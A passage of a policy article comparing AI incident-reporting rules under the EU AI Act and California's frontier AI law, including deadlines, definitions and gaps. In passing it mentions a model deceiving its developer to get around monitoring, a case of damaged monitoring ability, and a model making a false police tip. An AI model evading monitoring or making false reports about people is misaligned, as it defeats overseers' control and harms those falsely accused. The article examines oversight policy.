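A separate article of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It requires their providers to investigate serious incidents and report them, generally within 15 days. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review.

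California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the act's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

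The California report need contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It need not mention any earlier decision. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. Employees may reveal more about the blunt end, because the Act protects those who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. They would know about a backlog of warnings or a rushed release.

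Google would probably not have to report its accidental penalty under either law, since the penalty harmed nobody and affected only a small experimental run. Reports under both laws mostly provide lagging indicators. A rule requiring companies to report when they discover they have damaged their ability to monitor a model would provide a leading indicator and let other developers check for the same mistake.

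The false police tip also probably wouldn't have to be reported under either law, because it did so little harm. Even if it had been serious enough to report, neither deadline would have required Anthropic to find it sooner. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers an incident, and the deadlines in the European code begin when it becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that reviews fewer transcripts will discover fewer incidents that it has to report.
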